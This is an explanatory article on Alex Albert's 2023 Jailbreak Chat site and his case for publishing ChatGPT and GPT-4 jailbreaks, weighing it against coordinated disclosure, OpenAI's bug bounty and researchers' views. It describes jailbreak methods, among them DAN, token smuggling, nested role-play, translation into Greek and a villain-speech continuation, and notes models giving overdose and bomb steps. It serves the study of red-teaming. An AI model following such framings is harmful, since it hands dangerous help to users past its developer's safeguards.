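# Alex Albert's 2023 arguments for publishing ChatGPT and GPT-4 jailbreaks

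## Jailbreak Chat and the GPT-4 prompts Albert published

Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up the website Jailbreak Chat in early 2023. The site collected prompts that made ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November, answer requests it would normally refuse. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and Albert began posting new prompts that worked on it too. Over the following month he argued, in a newsletter and in interviews, that many more people should publish jailbreaks.

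A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request its developer has trained it to refuse. The word comes from iPhones, which people had jailbroken a decade earlier by removing Apple's restrictions so that they could install whatever software they liked.

### Where a chatbot's refusals come from

Every chatbot of this kind starts out as a base model, which the developer trains solely to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. The base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. If it receives a question, it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. So the developer trains it further on examples of questions paired with suitable answers, a step known as instruction training.

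The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or rank several of the model's answers to the same request. The developer uses those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer a polite refusal over a recipe for explosives, refusing earns the higher score. Albert gave much the same outline in The Cognitive Revolution's *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, a podcast interview released on 20 April 2023, and added that he did not know OpenAI's exact steps.

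The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and his recollections show that models learn to follow instructions and to refuse them through separate training. The early version he used had already had some kind of instruction training and would attempt whatever he typed. When he made clear that he wanted malicious code, it wrote some. The public version was far harder to misuse. Labenz inferred, without inside knowledge, that OpenAI had since trained the model on many examples of requests to refuse.

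A model learns to refuse requests late in training, after it has already learned from plenty of unpleasant text. Andrea Miotti, head of AI policy at the startup Conjecture, told the technology news site Tech Monitor that rating-based training works only at an "outer layer" and does not really change the model's internal structure. In this view, which Albert shared, a jailbreak gets past the outer layer to the base model underneath.

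Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The phrase began with military planners who wanted someone to play the enemy, and OpenAI hired red teamers to attack its models for months before release. Jailbreaking overlaps with red teaming, but a jailbreak is a particular kind of attack, while red teaming is the wider exercise. Albert remarked that people often treat the two terms as synonyms. A company's red team normally reports to the company. Albert wanted crowdsourced red teaming, in which members of the public, rather than a team picked by the developer, attack the system.

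### From Reddit threads to a website

In the summer of 2022, Albert and his friends played with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to see what funny things they could get out of it. They used the company's "playground", a web page for trying out prompts. That autumn he built a few chat applications. After ChatGPT appeared, he used it for homework, among other things, and then came across the Reddit forums where people were trading jailbreaks.

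The best-known of these jailbreaks was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which had appeared in December 2022 and told ChatGPT to play an AI without the usual rules. Albert also wrote new jailbreaks, almost daily by his own account. He found the sharing of prompts disorganised. People pasted huge blocks of text into posts that were soon buried, and OpenAI seemed to him to be updating ChatGPT about every two weeks, so a prompt from two months earlier might no longer work.

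In Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, Albert said he wanted Jailbreak Chat to be a central repository where people could look at existing jailbreaks and build on them. He scraped prompts from Reddit and elsewhere online and added his own. Visitors could copy prompts, link to them, vote them up or down, and submit new ones. The site's name reflects his original plan to give each company's chatbot its own section, which he dropped when he found that the same jailbreaks worked on all of them with slight changes.

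The fullest outside description of the site is in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which used archived copies of it, the earliest from 26 February 2023, to study how jailbreaks change and how well automatic detectors keep up. The site posted submissions after a brief vetting. Logged-in users could vote and change their votes at any time, and the page listed prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). Since users could withdraw support from a prompt that had stopped working, Piet and colleagues treated net votes as a rough signal of a jailbreak's success over time. The signal is rough because each vote records what one visitor thought after trying one request, and a famous prompt collects more votes than an obscure one that works just as well.

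They also divide a malicious prompt into the exploit, which is the text that gets around the model's training, and the payload, which is the forbidden question. Some jailbreaks work with only one payload, while universal jailbreaks, the kind Jailbreak Chat collected, work with almost any. Universal jailbreaks are much easier to share because people can use them without understanding why they work.

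Albert's newsletter, The Prompt Report, grew out of the site. He started it in February 2023 because, as he told VentureBeat for *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, he wanted somewhere to write about his jailbreaking and general AI news. It came out on Thursdays and mixed commentary with prompting tips, links, jokes and a "jailbreak of the week". By the second half of March it had just over 2,500 subscribers.

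### The jailbreak score

Votes could show which prompts people liked. Albert wanted something closer to a measurement, so he devised the jailbreak score, which he announced on 16 March in *GPT-4 has ruined jailbreaks*, the fourth issue of the newsletter.

Albert wrote about 50 test questions, ranging from a request to say a bad word to questions about weapons and killing. For each jailbreak on the site, he used OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to a model, to put the questions to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the standard version of ChatGPT. He then had GPT-3.5 read each response and return "true" if it contained anything offensive and "false" if it didn't. A jailbreak's score was the number of responses marked "true". The site listed around 70 prompts at the time, so the test produced roughly 3,500 responses, too many to mark easily by hand.

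The method has limits. Eliciting a swear word earns one point, the same as eliciting instructions for a weapon, though a prompt that works on all 50 questions must have worked on the worst of them. The method tests only for offensiveness, so an offensive answer counts even if it is wrong or useless. GPT-3.5 also graded its own answers, and Albert described no step that compared its grades with a person's.

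The scores also went out of date quickly. Albert had computed them before GPT-4 came out and promised to redo them once he had API access to the new model, but in mid-April he said he had not yet done so. The top-scoring prompt, Evil Confidant, casts the chatbot as a wicked accomplice. In a Bloomberg profile of Albert, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) reported that the prompt seemed to work only occasionally on GPT-4.

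Albert applied a stricter and less formal test to the prompts he promoted on Twitter. He said he would post a jailbreak only if it had answered the very worst questions he could ask, and that he had come to apply the same rule to anything he added to the site. He did not publish those answers. Instead, he usually showed a villain's plan to turn all of humanity into paperclips, a stock AI joke based on a thought experiment about a machine with a badly chosen goal. Some readers replied that they could easily get the paperclip speech too. Albert agreed, and said he was holding back the outputs that had persuaded him. Readers who did not try a jailbreak themselves therefore had to rely largely on his word for how severe it was.

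### Four weeks of GPT-4 jailbreaks

When Albert tested the roughly 70 jailbreak prompts he had listed on GPT-4, only a handful still worked to his satisfaction. He told his subscribers that jailbreakers would now have to think about how the model worked instead of writing one variation after another.

Albert first jailbroke GPT-4 on 16 March, two days after its release (one day, according to VentureBeat's headline). The technique is called "token smuggling", a token being one of the short chunks of text that a language model processes. It breaks a forbidden request into pieces inside what looks like a programming task, so that the request never appears whole in the user's message.

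The underlying idea came from Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student in computer science at Georgia Tech, and Albert acknowledged in the post that it was not his own. Vice reports that Kumar came up with the GPT-4 jailbreak less than two days after the model's release, whereas Tech Monitor describes a method that he had pioneered earlier and tried again as soon as GPT-4 appeared. The earlier date fits better with Albert's newsletter, where he wrote that Kumar had tried to contact OpenAI about the technique weeks before. Albert had seen Kumar use it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot for one very specific request. He asked Kumar's permission to develop it, then combined it with a similar trick from a research paper on "payload splitting". In about a day, he made Kumar's exploit universal, in the terms that Piet and colleagues use, so that it would work with any question.

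Albert supposed that it worked because the model, or some filter on top of it, recognised forbidden requests as whole phrases. A phrase split into pieces would get past, and once the model had reassembled it in its own output, it would tend to continue in the same direction, because a language model bases each new word on the words before it. Within a month he was no longer sure, since several of his later jailbreaks worked even though they stated the forbidden request openly.

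The post spread much further than he had expected. In *Why everyone should write jailbreaks* (2023), the issue he sent out a week later, Albert reported that it had received more than 1.4 million views and reached fourth place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, with over 440 upvotes. The newsletter gained 1,304 subscribers that week, up from 414 the week before. Earlier on 16 March, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had reposted another of Albert's posts about jailbreaks with an approving comment.

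On 18 March Albert added two more, UCAR and AIM. In both, the model plays a character or tells a story, and another character within that fiction gives the answer. Albert compared this to the dreams within dreams in the film *Inception* and counted three levels of simulation in UCAR. He had adapted UCAR from a version on the blog Pirate Wires, so here too he was developing and publicising an existing idea.

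It is less clear who came up with another GPT-4 prompt from these weeks, which gets the model to treat a forbidden request as a translation task, for instance between Greek and English. On the podcast, Albert called the Greek jailbreak his own. He said the idea came from reading that GPT's training text was mostly English, which made him wonder whether OpenAI had done less to train refusals in other languages. On 8 April, Metz reported Albert as saying that a Jailbreak Chat user had recently sent him the details of a similar prompt called TranslatorBot. The Greek jailbreak and TranslatorBot may or may not be the same prompt.

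The jailbreak of 5 April was the most elaborate of the series, and Albert thought it might be the most complex anyone had yet made for GPT-4. It built on a discovery circulating on Twitter that GPT-4 could shorten a text into symbols and abbreviations that people could barely read but that it could expand again. Albert combined this compression with prompts to imitate a base model and a character. When he made it, he had already written in that week's newsletter, *How OpenAI took the fun out of GPT-4*, that he had no jailbreak to share, so he had to add a note at the end.

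Five days later he published a simpler one. "Text continuation", which he included in a Twitter thread on 10 April and made jailbreak of the week in *Is GPT-4 safe to use?* (2023), sets up a scene in which a villain is about to explain himself and leaves the model to continue the speech. It took him under ten minutes. The prompt was plain role-play, much like the first ChatGPT jailbreaks of December 2022, which Albert had told Vice in March no longer worked on GPT-4. He admitted that its success had made him rethink how complicated a GPT-4 jailbreak needed to be. It is the most informative of the series because Albert, a student, had spent weeks devising increasingly intricate ways around GPT-4's training before finding that a slight variation on a trick OpenAI had already dealt with was enough.

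### The move to Anthropic

During the podcast recording, Albert mentioned that Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had given more specific detail than GPT-4 in response to the same jailbreak. Labenz offered to introduce him to people at Anthropic. About a year later, Albert returned to The Cognitive Revolution for *Claude Interpreter* and said that after the first interview he had talked to people at several AI companies and gone through Anthropic's hiring process. He joined Anthropic in June 2023 as its first prompt engineer, with the title "prompt engineer and librarian". He worked on large customers' prompts and tested new versions of Claude, and by the second interview he had just begun to lead the company's developer relations. Jailbreak Chat stayed up after he left university, but by 2025 Piet and colleagues described it as no longer maintained.

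## Why Albert said people should write and share jailbreaks

Albert started writing jailbreaks for fun, which he told The Cognitive Revolution was still his main reason. He told Metz that getting a forbidden answer felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. When strangers who had seen his GPT-4 posts asked why he wrote jailbreaks, he gave three reasons in his newsletter issue *Report #5*, *Why everyone should write jailbreaks* (Albert, 2023). He argued that a crowd would find more kinds of attack than a laboratory could. He also argued that jailbreaks would expose the choices OpenAI had made in fine-tuning (the instruction training and RLHF that turn a base model into a chatbot) and draw the public into the debate about AI.

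### More attackers, and sooner

Albert contrasted 1,000 people writing jailbreaks with "10 AI researchers stuck in a lab", using the numbers for effect. He thought that OpenAI's hired red team could not cover everything, even with months of testing. A crowd has more varied ideas, and its members can build on each other's jailbreaks if they publish them. Several of his own GPT-4 prompts extended someone else's trick. He told VentureBeat he hoped his first GPT-4 jailbreak would show others that it could be done, as Roger Bannister's four-minute mile had.

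Labenz, who had seen OpenAI's testing from the inside, largely agreed. On the podcast he said he would make the next red team 10 times bigger, or perhaps 100 times, but even then he expected some attacks to appear only after release. For instance, people had begun hiding text in their web pages for chatbots to read, and he doubted a company could foresee everything millions of website owners might try.

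Albert also hoped researchers would study his jailbreaks. He lacked the means to investigate properly why the prompts worked, so he named the techniques and posted them.

Albert also wanted people to find the weaknesses right away instead of five years later, when some far stronger "GPT-X" would be public. That helps only if later models have similar weaknesses, and his own experience was mixed. He wrote in *Report #4* that only seven of his older prompts still worked well on GPT-4, yet in April the role-play trick from the previous December worked again with slight changes. Individual prompts seem to go out of date faster than general types of attack. A crowd that produces 1,000 versions of one prompt is therefore much less useful than Albert's figure suggests, unless some of its members come up with new types of attack.

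### "The clickbait of the AI world"

Albert thought discussion of AI was confined to a small circle on Twitter, which he compared to a high school lunch table. A jailbreak could attract someone who would never read a technical post about the size of OpenAI's next model. On the podcast he called jailbreaks "the clickbait of the AI world" because people come to see what shocking thing ChatGPT has said and then discover there is much more to the subject. He had become interested in roughly the same way. Acquaintances who saw press articles about him would ask what a jailbreak was, and then what these models could do.

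Albert's clickbait was an odd choice, because he thought public fear of AI was a problem. He made that argument in *AI needs the Hollywood treatment* (Albert, 2023), an essay he sent out on 26 April, after Snapchat had put a chatbot at the top of every user's message list and thousands of people had complained. He blamed the reaction partly on decades of AI horror stories. He proposed that film studios and technology companies make films showing AI's benefits, much as Disney had made films for the American war effort in the 1940s, though he acknowledged that some of Disney's were ugly propaganda. But in the weeks before the essay, Albert had posted screenshots of GPT-4's plans for turning humanity into paperclips, which would have been another horror story to a newcomer who saw nothing else.

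Albert had suggested to some OpenAI employees that the company use jailbreaks for teaching by showing people the output, explaining why the model might have produced it, and describing how the company tries to set limits. That would make the third reason considerably stronger, since a shocking screenshot by itself teaches very little. After joining Anthropic, he told subscribers in *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (Albert, 2023) that he still wanted to demystify AI "so that everyone can join the conversation".

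### Small harm now, greater harm later

Albert thought people could publish jailbreaks to make the models safer without doing serious damage in the meantime. He told VentureBeat that the safety concerns about GPT-4 were "overplayed at the moment", and called its hacking instructions terrible. On the podcast he argued that a dedicated person could find much of the same information online.

In *Report 8*, Albert (2023) wrote that jailbreaks were a minor issue for now, "mainly due to the models' inherent limitations", and that he believed GPT-4 was safe enough to use. He still thought jailbreaks mattered a great deal. He called them "a harbinger" of a time when models would be much stronger and developers would still lack a fully reliable way to align them, which means getting them to behave reliably as people intend.

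These claims are consistent because the harm from jailbreaks depends on both how easily people can break a model and what the model can then do for them. Albert judged that GPT-4 was fairly easy to break but could not do much damage. If later models can do more and are still breakable, the same kind of prompt becomes dangerous. On this view, the best time to publish jailbreaks is while they do little harm, because people can learn how the attacks work without their mistakes having serious consequences.

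The argument therefore holds only if models become more capable, their training remains breakable, and what people learn from breaking GPT-4 applies to later models. Few people in the field doubted in 2023 that models would become more capable, but Albert's evidence on breakability was mixed. OpenAI said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content, and his own test of the old prompts had persuaded him that the figure was about right. A few more improvements of that size would leave very little to warn about. But a month later his simple role-play prompt got past the improved training. Albert treated that kind of result as the better guide to the future, and told VentureBeat that the security of language models would "always be a cat-and-mouse game".

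Albert's claim about present harm is weaker than he made it sound, because some harms don't depend on how capable a model is. Vice reported that Kumar's prompts had got GPT-4 to give detailed steps for overdosing on pills. An answer like that could badly hurt a person in crisis even if it came from an ordinary model, and even though a dedicated searcher could have found it elsewhere.

### Who decides what a model may say

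Albert's deeper complaint was about authority. He asked in Vice, "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" If the company was going to decide, he wanted it to state its values specifically and take more public input than it had so far. He said the real problem would be a later model whose values outsiders couldn't discern because a company had chosen them in private, not GPT-4 using bad words.

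He had made a similar point in *Report #4*, two days after GPT-4's release. He admitted that the model's new resistance to requests for weapons might be good, but thought it started a slippery slope toward people relying more and more on a model to judge what "crosses the line". Over a few generations, he wrote, this would become dystopian. One of the pessimistic futures he described to Labenz was similar, with a few people controlling the technology and authoritarian governments using it to gain power over everyone else.

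Albert said on the podcast that he was fine with a model blocking requests close to what society had already agreed to make illegal, such as killing people and making illegal drugs. He considered everything else a grey area where users should have much more control over how the model treats them. This included things like medical or legal advice, which ChatGPT was reluctant to give. He thought OpenAI was on the right track because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in an interview that he did not like being scolded by a model either. Albert also accepted that a product for a particular audience could be stricter, and that a Disney chatbot talking to children, for example, should not produce what his jailbreaks produced.

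Existing law is a less exact guide to what a chatbot should explain than it seems, because it differs between countries and mostly governs what people do. For example, a description of how a poison works might help a murderer or a nurse.

The jailbreaks also fit this position badly. The prompts he promoted had all passed his test of getting a model to answer the worst questions, such as how to make a weapon, which he thought a model should refuse. A universal jailbreak removes the limits he accepted along with the ones he disliked, so it makes sense as a test of a model's defences but is a poor example of the chatbot he wanted. A milder prompt often works for requests in the grey area. Labenz got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to act as a doctor by explaining that he wanted to prepare for an appointment the next day.

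### What RLHF costs

Albert's other objection to heavy fine-tuning was that it made models dull. In *Report 7*, the issue of 6 April, he suspected that because RLHF rewards helpful and obedient answers, the model settles on the kind that reliably scores well and stops producing unusual ones, even though its original training text was full of them. This narrowing is called mode collapse, and Albert thought it was why ChatGPT sounded robotic even when he asked it to write like the novelist David Foster Wallace. He quoted a blog post that compared RLHF to school, where years of marks teach children to give the expected answer instead of experimenting.

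Albert thought fine-tuning had made the models worse at stories and sonnets, but his evidence was thin and came from his own impressions of a few outputs. He reprinted two responses to a request for a joke, taken from the system card, OpenAI's document on GPT-4's risks. The early version of the model had attempted an offensive joke, and he thought it showed at least some grasp of humour that the released version had lost. He also told Metz that ChatGPT imitated Ernest Hemingway's concise style more closely when he jailbroke it. Labenz thought the public GPT-4 might be a bit worse than the early version at acting as a doctor or lawyer, but he suspected his own bias and had little experience of using either for creative writing. Albert himself expected that fine-tuning had done little damage to practical question-answering and might have improved it.

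He also acknowledged a dispute over whether RLHF causes mode collapse at all. In a postscript to *Report 7*, he referred readers to a post about it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, then to a rebuttal and a rebuttal of that rebuttal. He wrote that too little alignment work might lead to the release of a model detached from human values, while too much would handicap a very powerful invention. He proposed no remedy, but mentioned Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written set of principles, as one possible alternative.

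### What a jailbreak can reveal about fine-tuning

The second of his three reasons depends on the idea that clever prompts can reach the base model, a view Albert had held since February, when he wrote in *Report #1* that they could "peel away the mask" (Albert, 2023). In *Report #5* he spoke of exposing "the underbelly of the beast". If jailbreaks did reach the base model, anyone could compare an ordinary answer with a jailbroken one to see what OpenAI's fine-tuning had changed.

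Two weeks after *Report #5*, however, Albert wrote in *Report 7* that, in his experience, even jailbreaks did not crack "the RLHF shell". When he asked a jailbroken GPT-4 to hack into someone's computer, it gave the most basic instructions imaginable, and they were inaccurate. He believed the base model could have written an answer ten times more complex.

This is to be expected, because a jailbreak changes only the prompt, and the fine-tuned model still writes the forbidden answer. The prompt usually also tells the model to play a villain, so a villainous reply is weak evidence of any underlying bias. The admission rules out treating jailbroken output as a sample of the base model. It does not quite contradict the Hemingway remark, since a jailbreak might loosen a model's style while its answers to dangerous questions stay thin.

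Jailbreaks can still show where refusal training stops working. If GPT-4 refuses a request in plain English but answers the same request in disguise, it has kept some of the relevant knowledge, and its refusal depends on how the user puts the question. The Greek jailbreak is a good example. Albert suggested on the podcast that OpenAI had perhaps done less fine-tuning in Greek, which is the sort of finding about a fine-tuning choice that *Report #5* had promised. This explanation fits much better than his earlier one, because GPT-4 understood the Greek well enough to answer it. In *Report #6*, he had suggested that the jailbreak showed GPT didn't understand concepts, since a model that connected the same idea across languages would have recognised the request and refused.

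Jailbreaks cannot answer the questions Albert most wanted answered: what guidelines OpenAI gave the people who rated answers, and what it was deciding when it applied them. Many different sets of instructions could produce the same refusal, so no prompt can recover the guidelines from the model's replies. OpenAI would have to publish them, as it had already done with some of its training data.

Outsiders would learn more from comparing a model before and after fine-tuning than from a jailbreak, and OpenAI had released a few such comparisons. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out on the day of GPT-4's release that the appendices to its technical report included harmful outputs from before and after the company tried to suppress them. Albert relied on these examples when he described what the base model could do. They are limited as evidence because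 OpenAI chose them and they probably did not come from the base model. Labenz told Albert on the podcast that he believed the early GPT-4 had already been through RLHF, and that OpenAI's testers had hardly used the raw model. If so, RLHF alone did not make GPT-4's answers thin, and the refusal training OpenAI added afterwards is the likelier cause.

This also affects Albert's claim about present harm. In *Report 8* he attributed the low harm to the models' inherent limitations. But he had told readers in March that the early GPT-4 gave long, detailed explanations of how to make dangerous chemicals at home. The model had the ability, and the fine-tuning he objected to was apparently preventing jailbreakers from using most of it. He admitted he was "a little shocked" by how much further Claude went.

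### The pause, regulation and GPT-5

On 29 March 2023, an open letter called on AI companies to pause for six months before making systems more powerful than GPT-4. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, according to *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023). Albert had called jailbreaks a harbinger, but he did not think the pause was necessary.

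When Labenz asked him about it, Albert used three scenarios from Anthropic's website: an optimistic one in which current alignment methods are enough, a pessimistic one in which nothing will work, and an intermediate one in which success takes a great deal of effort. He placed himself in the middle. He said a pause might help people think about where AI was heading, but they could do that while work on the models continued. He called his confidence that humanity would manage a gut feeling and said his views on AI safety were still changing.

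He was firmer about regulation, saying that government rules at this point would be "way too early" and would hold back valuable uses of AI. He had already written in *Report #4* that he would hate to see the troubles of Snapchat's chatbot lead to more regulation. This leaves a gap in his argument about values, because he wanted society to decide what limits to place on language models but did not want governments to act yet, and societies usually limit companies through governments. In the meantime, the public would have to rely on persuading OpenAI.

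Labenz also asked whether Albert would hold back any jailbreaks, perhaps for a GPT-5. Albert said that with the models then available, he was in the "sunlight's the best disinfectant" camp. He said GPT-5 could be "a whole different ballgame", especially if people built agents on it that could move around websites by themselves, and that he would probably have to use some discretion about what he published. He did not say what a model would have to be able to do for him to stop publishing.

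## How OpenAI, security testers and researchers responded

By Albert's account, most replies to his GPT-4 posts were encouraging, but a few people asked why he had done it, and some asked why he had not gone to OpenAI first. OpenAI's president praised one of his posts. Few researchers addressed him directly. Much of the expert comment in March and April 2023 was about jailbreaking in general or OpenAI's own testing of GPT-4.

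### Telling OpenAI first

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software often report it privately and publish only after the company has had time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Heather Frase, who had been on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, favoured it for jailbreaks too. The argument for it is that publishing a flaw reveals it to everyone at once, including people who could never have found it themselves, and this applies especially to universal jailbreaks.

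OpenAI's testing before the release shows that private reporting can help make a model safer. In the Financial Times, Murgia (2023) reported that the company had about 50 people attack GPT-4 over six months. One of them thought the model would help people do chemistry faster, but also saw a significant risk of "people doing dangerous chemistry". OpenAI used the findings to keep such answers out of the public version. Nobody outside the project could use the model in the meantime, an advantage Albert lacked. GPT-4 was already public when he found his jailbreaks, so someone else could have found the same trick while he waited.

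Albert answered in *Report #5* that OpenAI already knew about many of these vulnerabilities. He also thought jailbreaks were nowhere near as serious as flaws that exposed users' data, which he said people should certainly report in confidence. On the podcast, he gave the example of ChatGPT showing some users other people's message histories.

A data leak differs from a jailbreak in that it harms people who merely used the product, while a jailbreak changes the answers only for the person who types it in. That person may still use the answer to hurt someone, though, and the difference was already getting smaller. Three weeks later, in *Report 8*, Albert described jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection, meaning any crafted text that makes a model behave in ways its developer did not intend. He pointed out that attackers who hide such text in web pages can affect other people's conversations.

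His claim that OpenAI already knew is harder to check. He cited Kumar's attempt to contact the company weeks before the GPT-4 post. Kumar told Tech Monitor that he had emailed OpenAI about his workarounds but heard nothing until the prompts drew wide attention on Reddit and Twitter. The online magazine Freethink, however, reported that both men had shared their jailbreaks with OpenAI first.

These accounts may describe different events. GPT-4 was not yet out weeks before Albert's post, so Kumar could have warned OpenAI about token smuggling in general, and he and Albert could still have published the GPT-4 versions without telling the company first. Kumar's account to Tech Monitor also doesn't make clear whether he had already posted some of the prompts when he wrote to OpenAI.

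An unanswered email is weak evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem, but better evidence that private reporting only works if the company replies. Kumar got his reply after the prompts spread, which is the episode's best support for Albert's approach, although it is a single case. Albert could have done what security researchers usually do when a company doesn't reply, which is to set a deadline and publish when it passes.

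By mid-April he was more confident, telling The Cognitive Revolution he knew "for a fact" that OpenAI looked at Jailbreak Chat and used ideas from it for further fine-tuning. He did not say how he knew, though he had spoken to some of the company's employees. If he was right, publishing a jailbreak alerted OpenAI and everyone else to it at the same time.

A waiting period also protects people only if OpenAI fixes the jailbreak before the period ends, and it is unclear how fast the company could do that. When Vice ran Kumar's GPT-4 prompts a week after receiving them, the request about overdosing on pills produced steps for overcoming a pill addiction. Another answer began by condemning atheists and ended with a call for tolerance. Vice took these answers as a sign that OpenAI had patched the prompts, but the company did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

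Albert told VentureBeat that jailbreaks usually lasted longer than that, until more fine-tuning or a new model removed most of them. Labenz, speaking four weeks after GPT-4's release, did not think OpenAI had updated the model in ChatGPT at all. A chatbot can also answer the same prompt differently on different days, so Vice's second attempt does not show whether OpenAI had patched the prompts. If it had, a week's notice might have been enough for those prompts, but otherwise coordinated disclosure could have meant keeping quiet for months.

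### A bug bounty without jailbreaks

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, commented on Albert's work on 16 March, a few hours before the token smuggling post. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he wrote. He expected the stakes to rise a great deal over time, making it critical for models to withstand strong attacks. He added that OpenAI was "considering starting a bounty program/network of red-teamers". Albert's own argument for crowdsourced red teaming was very similar.

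Kumar, too, wanted a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, or else a larger red team with people from many backgrounds and jobs. Twitter had set a precedent outside ordinary software security by offering prize money to people who found harms in the algorithm that cropped its users' pictures. In March 2023, OpenAI already accepted bug reports but didn't pay for them.

On 11 April, OpenAI announced a paid bug bounty programme, run with the platform Bugcrowd, that excluded jailbreaks. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones (OpenAI, 2023). SC Media reported that 14 vulnerabilities earned rewards on the first day, with an average payout of $1,287.50.

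OpenAI's bug bounty programme would pay for a problem with a prompt or response only if it also had a verifiable effect on the security of one of the company's services. On the programme's Bugcrowd page, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, OpenAI explained that problems with a model's responses are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often take substantial research to address. It asked people to report them on a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

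This is a reasonable objection. When ChatGPT shows one user another's messages, engineers can find the faulty code, correct it and check that the leak has stopped. A jailbreak does not come from a faulty line of code, so OpenAI can train the model to refuse one wording and find that the next one works, as Albert's simple role-play prompt had just demonstrated. A company that paid for every working prompt would keep paying for near-copies. The exclusion alone therefore does not show that OpenAI thought jailbreaks were unimportant.

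Albert saw it less charitably. He had been keen to look at the programme because he remembered Brockman's post, and he headed his comments "OpenAI's jailbreak lip service". He told Labenz that he had never done the work for money. He was struck that OpenAI kept talking about its months of safety work, then offered nothing to people who found a way past it. He also wondered what the company told its big customers when they asked how a jailbreak might hurt their brands.

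In the newsletter, Albert suggested three reasons why OpenAI might never pay for jailbreaks: it was getting the work for free, it did not consider them a significant concern, and there were too many variations to reward them all. He acknowledged that he had benefited from the work himself, and agreed that jailbreaks were a minor issue for the time being and that the variations were countless.

The last problem is close to the reason OpenAI gave. Albert's answer was to reward the recurring tactics behind the variations. He argued that OpenAI could not have measured its 82% improvement in GPT-4's refusals if the number of jailbreaks were infinite, so it must have used a limited sample of requests. He concluded that it could pay people whose jailbreaks ended up in the sample for GPT-5. The reasoning is faulty, because a limited sample can measure a rate in an unlimited population, and the 82%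 figure was about requests for prohibited content, which need not contain a jailbreak.

The proposal works without that reasoning. If OpenAI paid once for each technique it later used in its tests, rewordings of the same technique would earn nothing extra. Deciding whom to pay would be harder. Token smuggling, for instance, drew on the work of several people, any of whom could have claimed a share.

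OpenAI's bounty programme barred people from publicly disclosing the vulnerabilities they submitted. Even if it had covered jailbreaks, Albert could not have both taken the money and let other people build on his prompts, as he wanted. He did not mention this conflict when he complained about the exclusion. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that the disclosure ban was "shortsighted" and that the public should know about risks a company chooses not to fix. She was talking about ordinary security flaws, but her criticism would apply at least as strongly to jailbreaks, since OpenAI had said it could not fix them directly.

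Albert said he would bet against OpenAI ever starting a bounty for red teaming, but OpenAI (2026) pays for jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards.

In the meantime, people who tested the models in public risked their accounts. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. But it would warn or suspend, and might ban, users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies, such as requests for malware or hateful content. A thorough tester probably could not stay within that rule. Albert's jailbreak score alone had involved thousands of prompts, many of them requests like these. OpenAI's hired testers had permission to send such prompts, while volunteers depended on the company's tolerance. Brockman's proposed network of red-teamers could have solved this problem by giving volunteers the same permission,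 even without paying them.

### What to do if jailbreaks keep working

Tech Monitor opened its article on jailbreaking with the villain's speech from Albert's "text continuation" prompt, but did not name Albert. When its journalist tried the prompt, ChatGPT gave crude instructions for building a bomb. The experts in the article commented on jailbreaking in general. They shared Albert's view that nobody could yet prevent it, but drew different conclusions.

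Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Oxford, saw no "immediately plausible candidates" for a way to stop jailbreaks. He thought this was perhaps a reason to try to pause development, and he had signed the March open letter calling for a pause. He objected that developers had built an extremely sophisticated technology and released it to almost the entire world overnight. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was more worried about where companies might use the models next. She said a system that goes wrong while running critical infrastructure could cause mass casualties, a more serious harm than offensive text on the internet.

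Albert thought a pause unnecessary and had told VentureBeat that AI was "not something we can stop, nor should we". He and Osborne disagreed mainly about whether defences would improve in time. Albert expected that breaking weak models would teach people enough to protect strong ones, but Osborne could not see what that protection would be. Osborne's doubt counts against Albert's optimism, but it also suggests that a six-month pause would be too short, because researchers would need a promising idea to work on during it.

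Andrea Miotti of Conjecture thought that research into the fundamental properties of language models could eventually make them more resilient, and that building the biggest model possible with "a little bit of patching on top" would not be enough. This is a serious objection to relying on a crowd, because published jailbreaks give a developer examples to train against but do not explain why the model failed.

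Albert agreed with part of this. He had called the filters companies place on top of a model a "band-aid", and he wanted researchers to use his prompts to find out what was happening inside the model. For him, then, public jailbreaking could support the kind of research Miotti wanted. But posting more prompts would not ensure that anyone did that research.

Leyla Hujer, co-founder of Preamble, an AI safety company that worked with OpenAI, described the usual defence as trial and error, in which human testers try tricks until one works and the developer then adds it to the training data. Preamble found this tedious and began using one language model to attack another until it produced something unexpected. Hujer still thought it would be hard to prevent jailbreaks altogether, because human language is so complex. But if the number of attempts is what matters, a machine can easily outdo Albert's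 1,000 volunteers, whose advantage would have to be thinking of attacks that a machine would not try.

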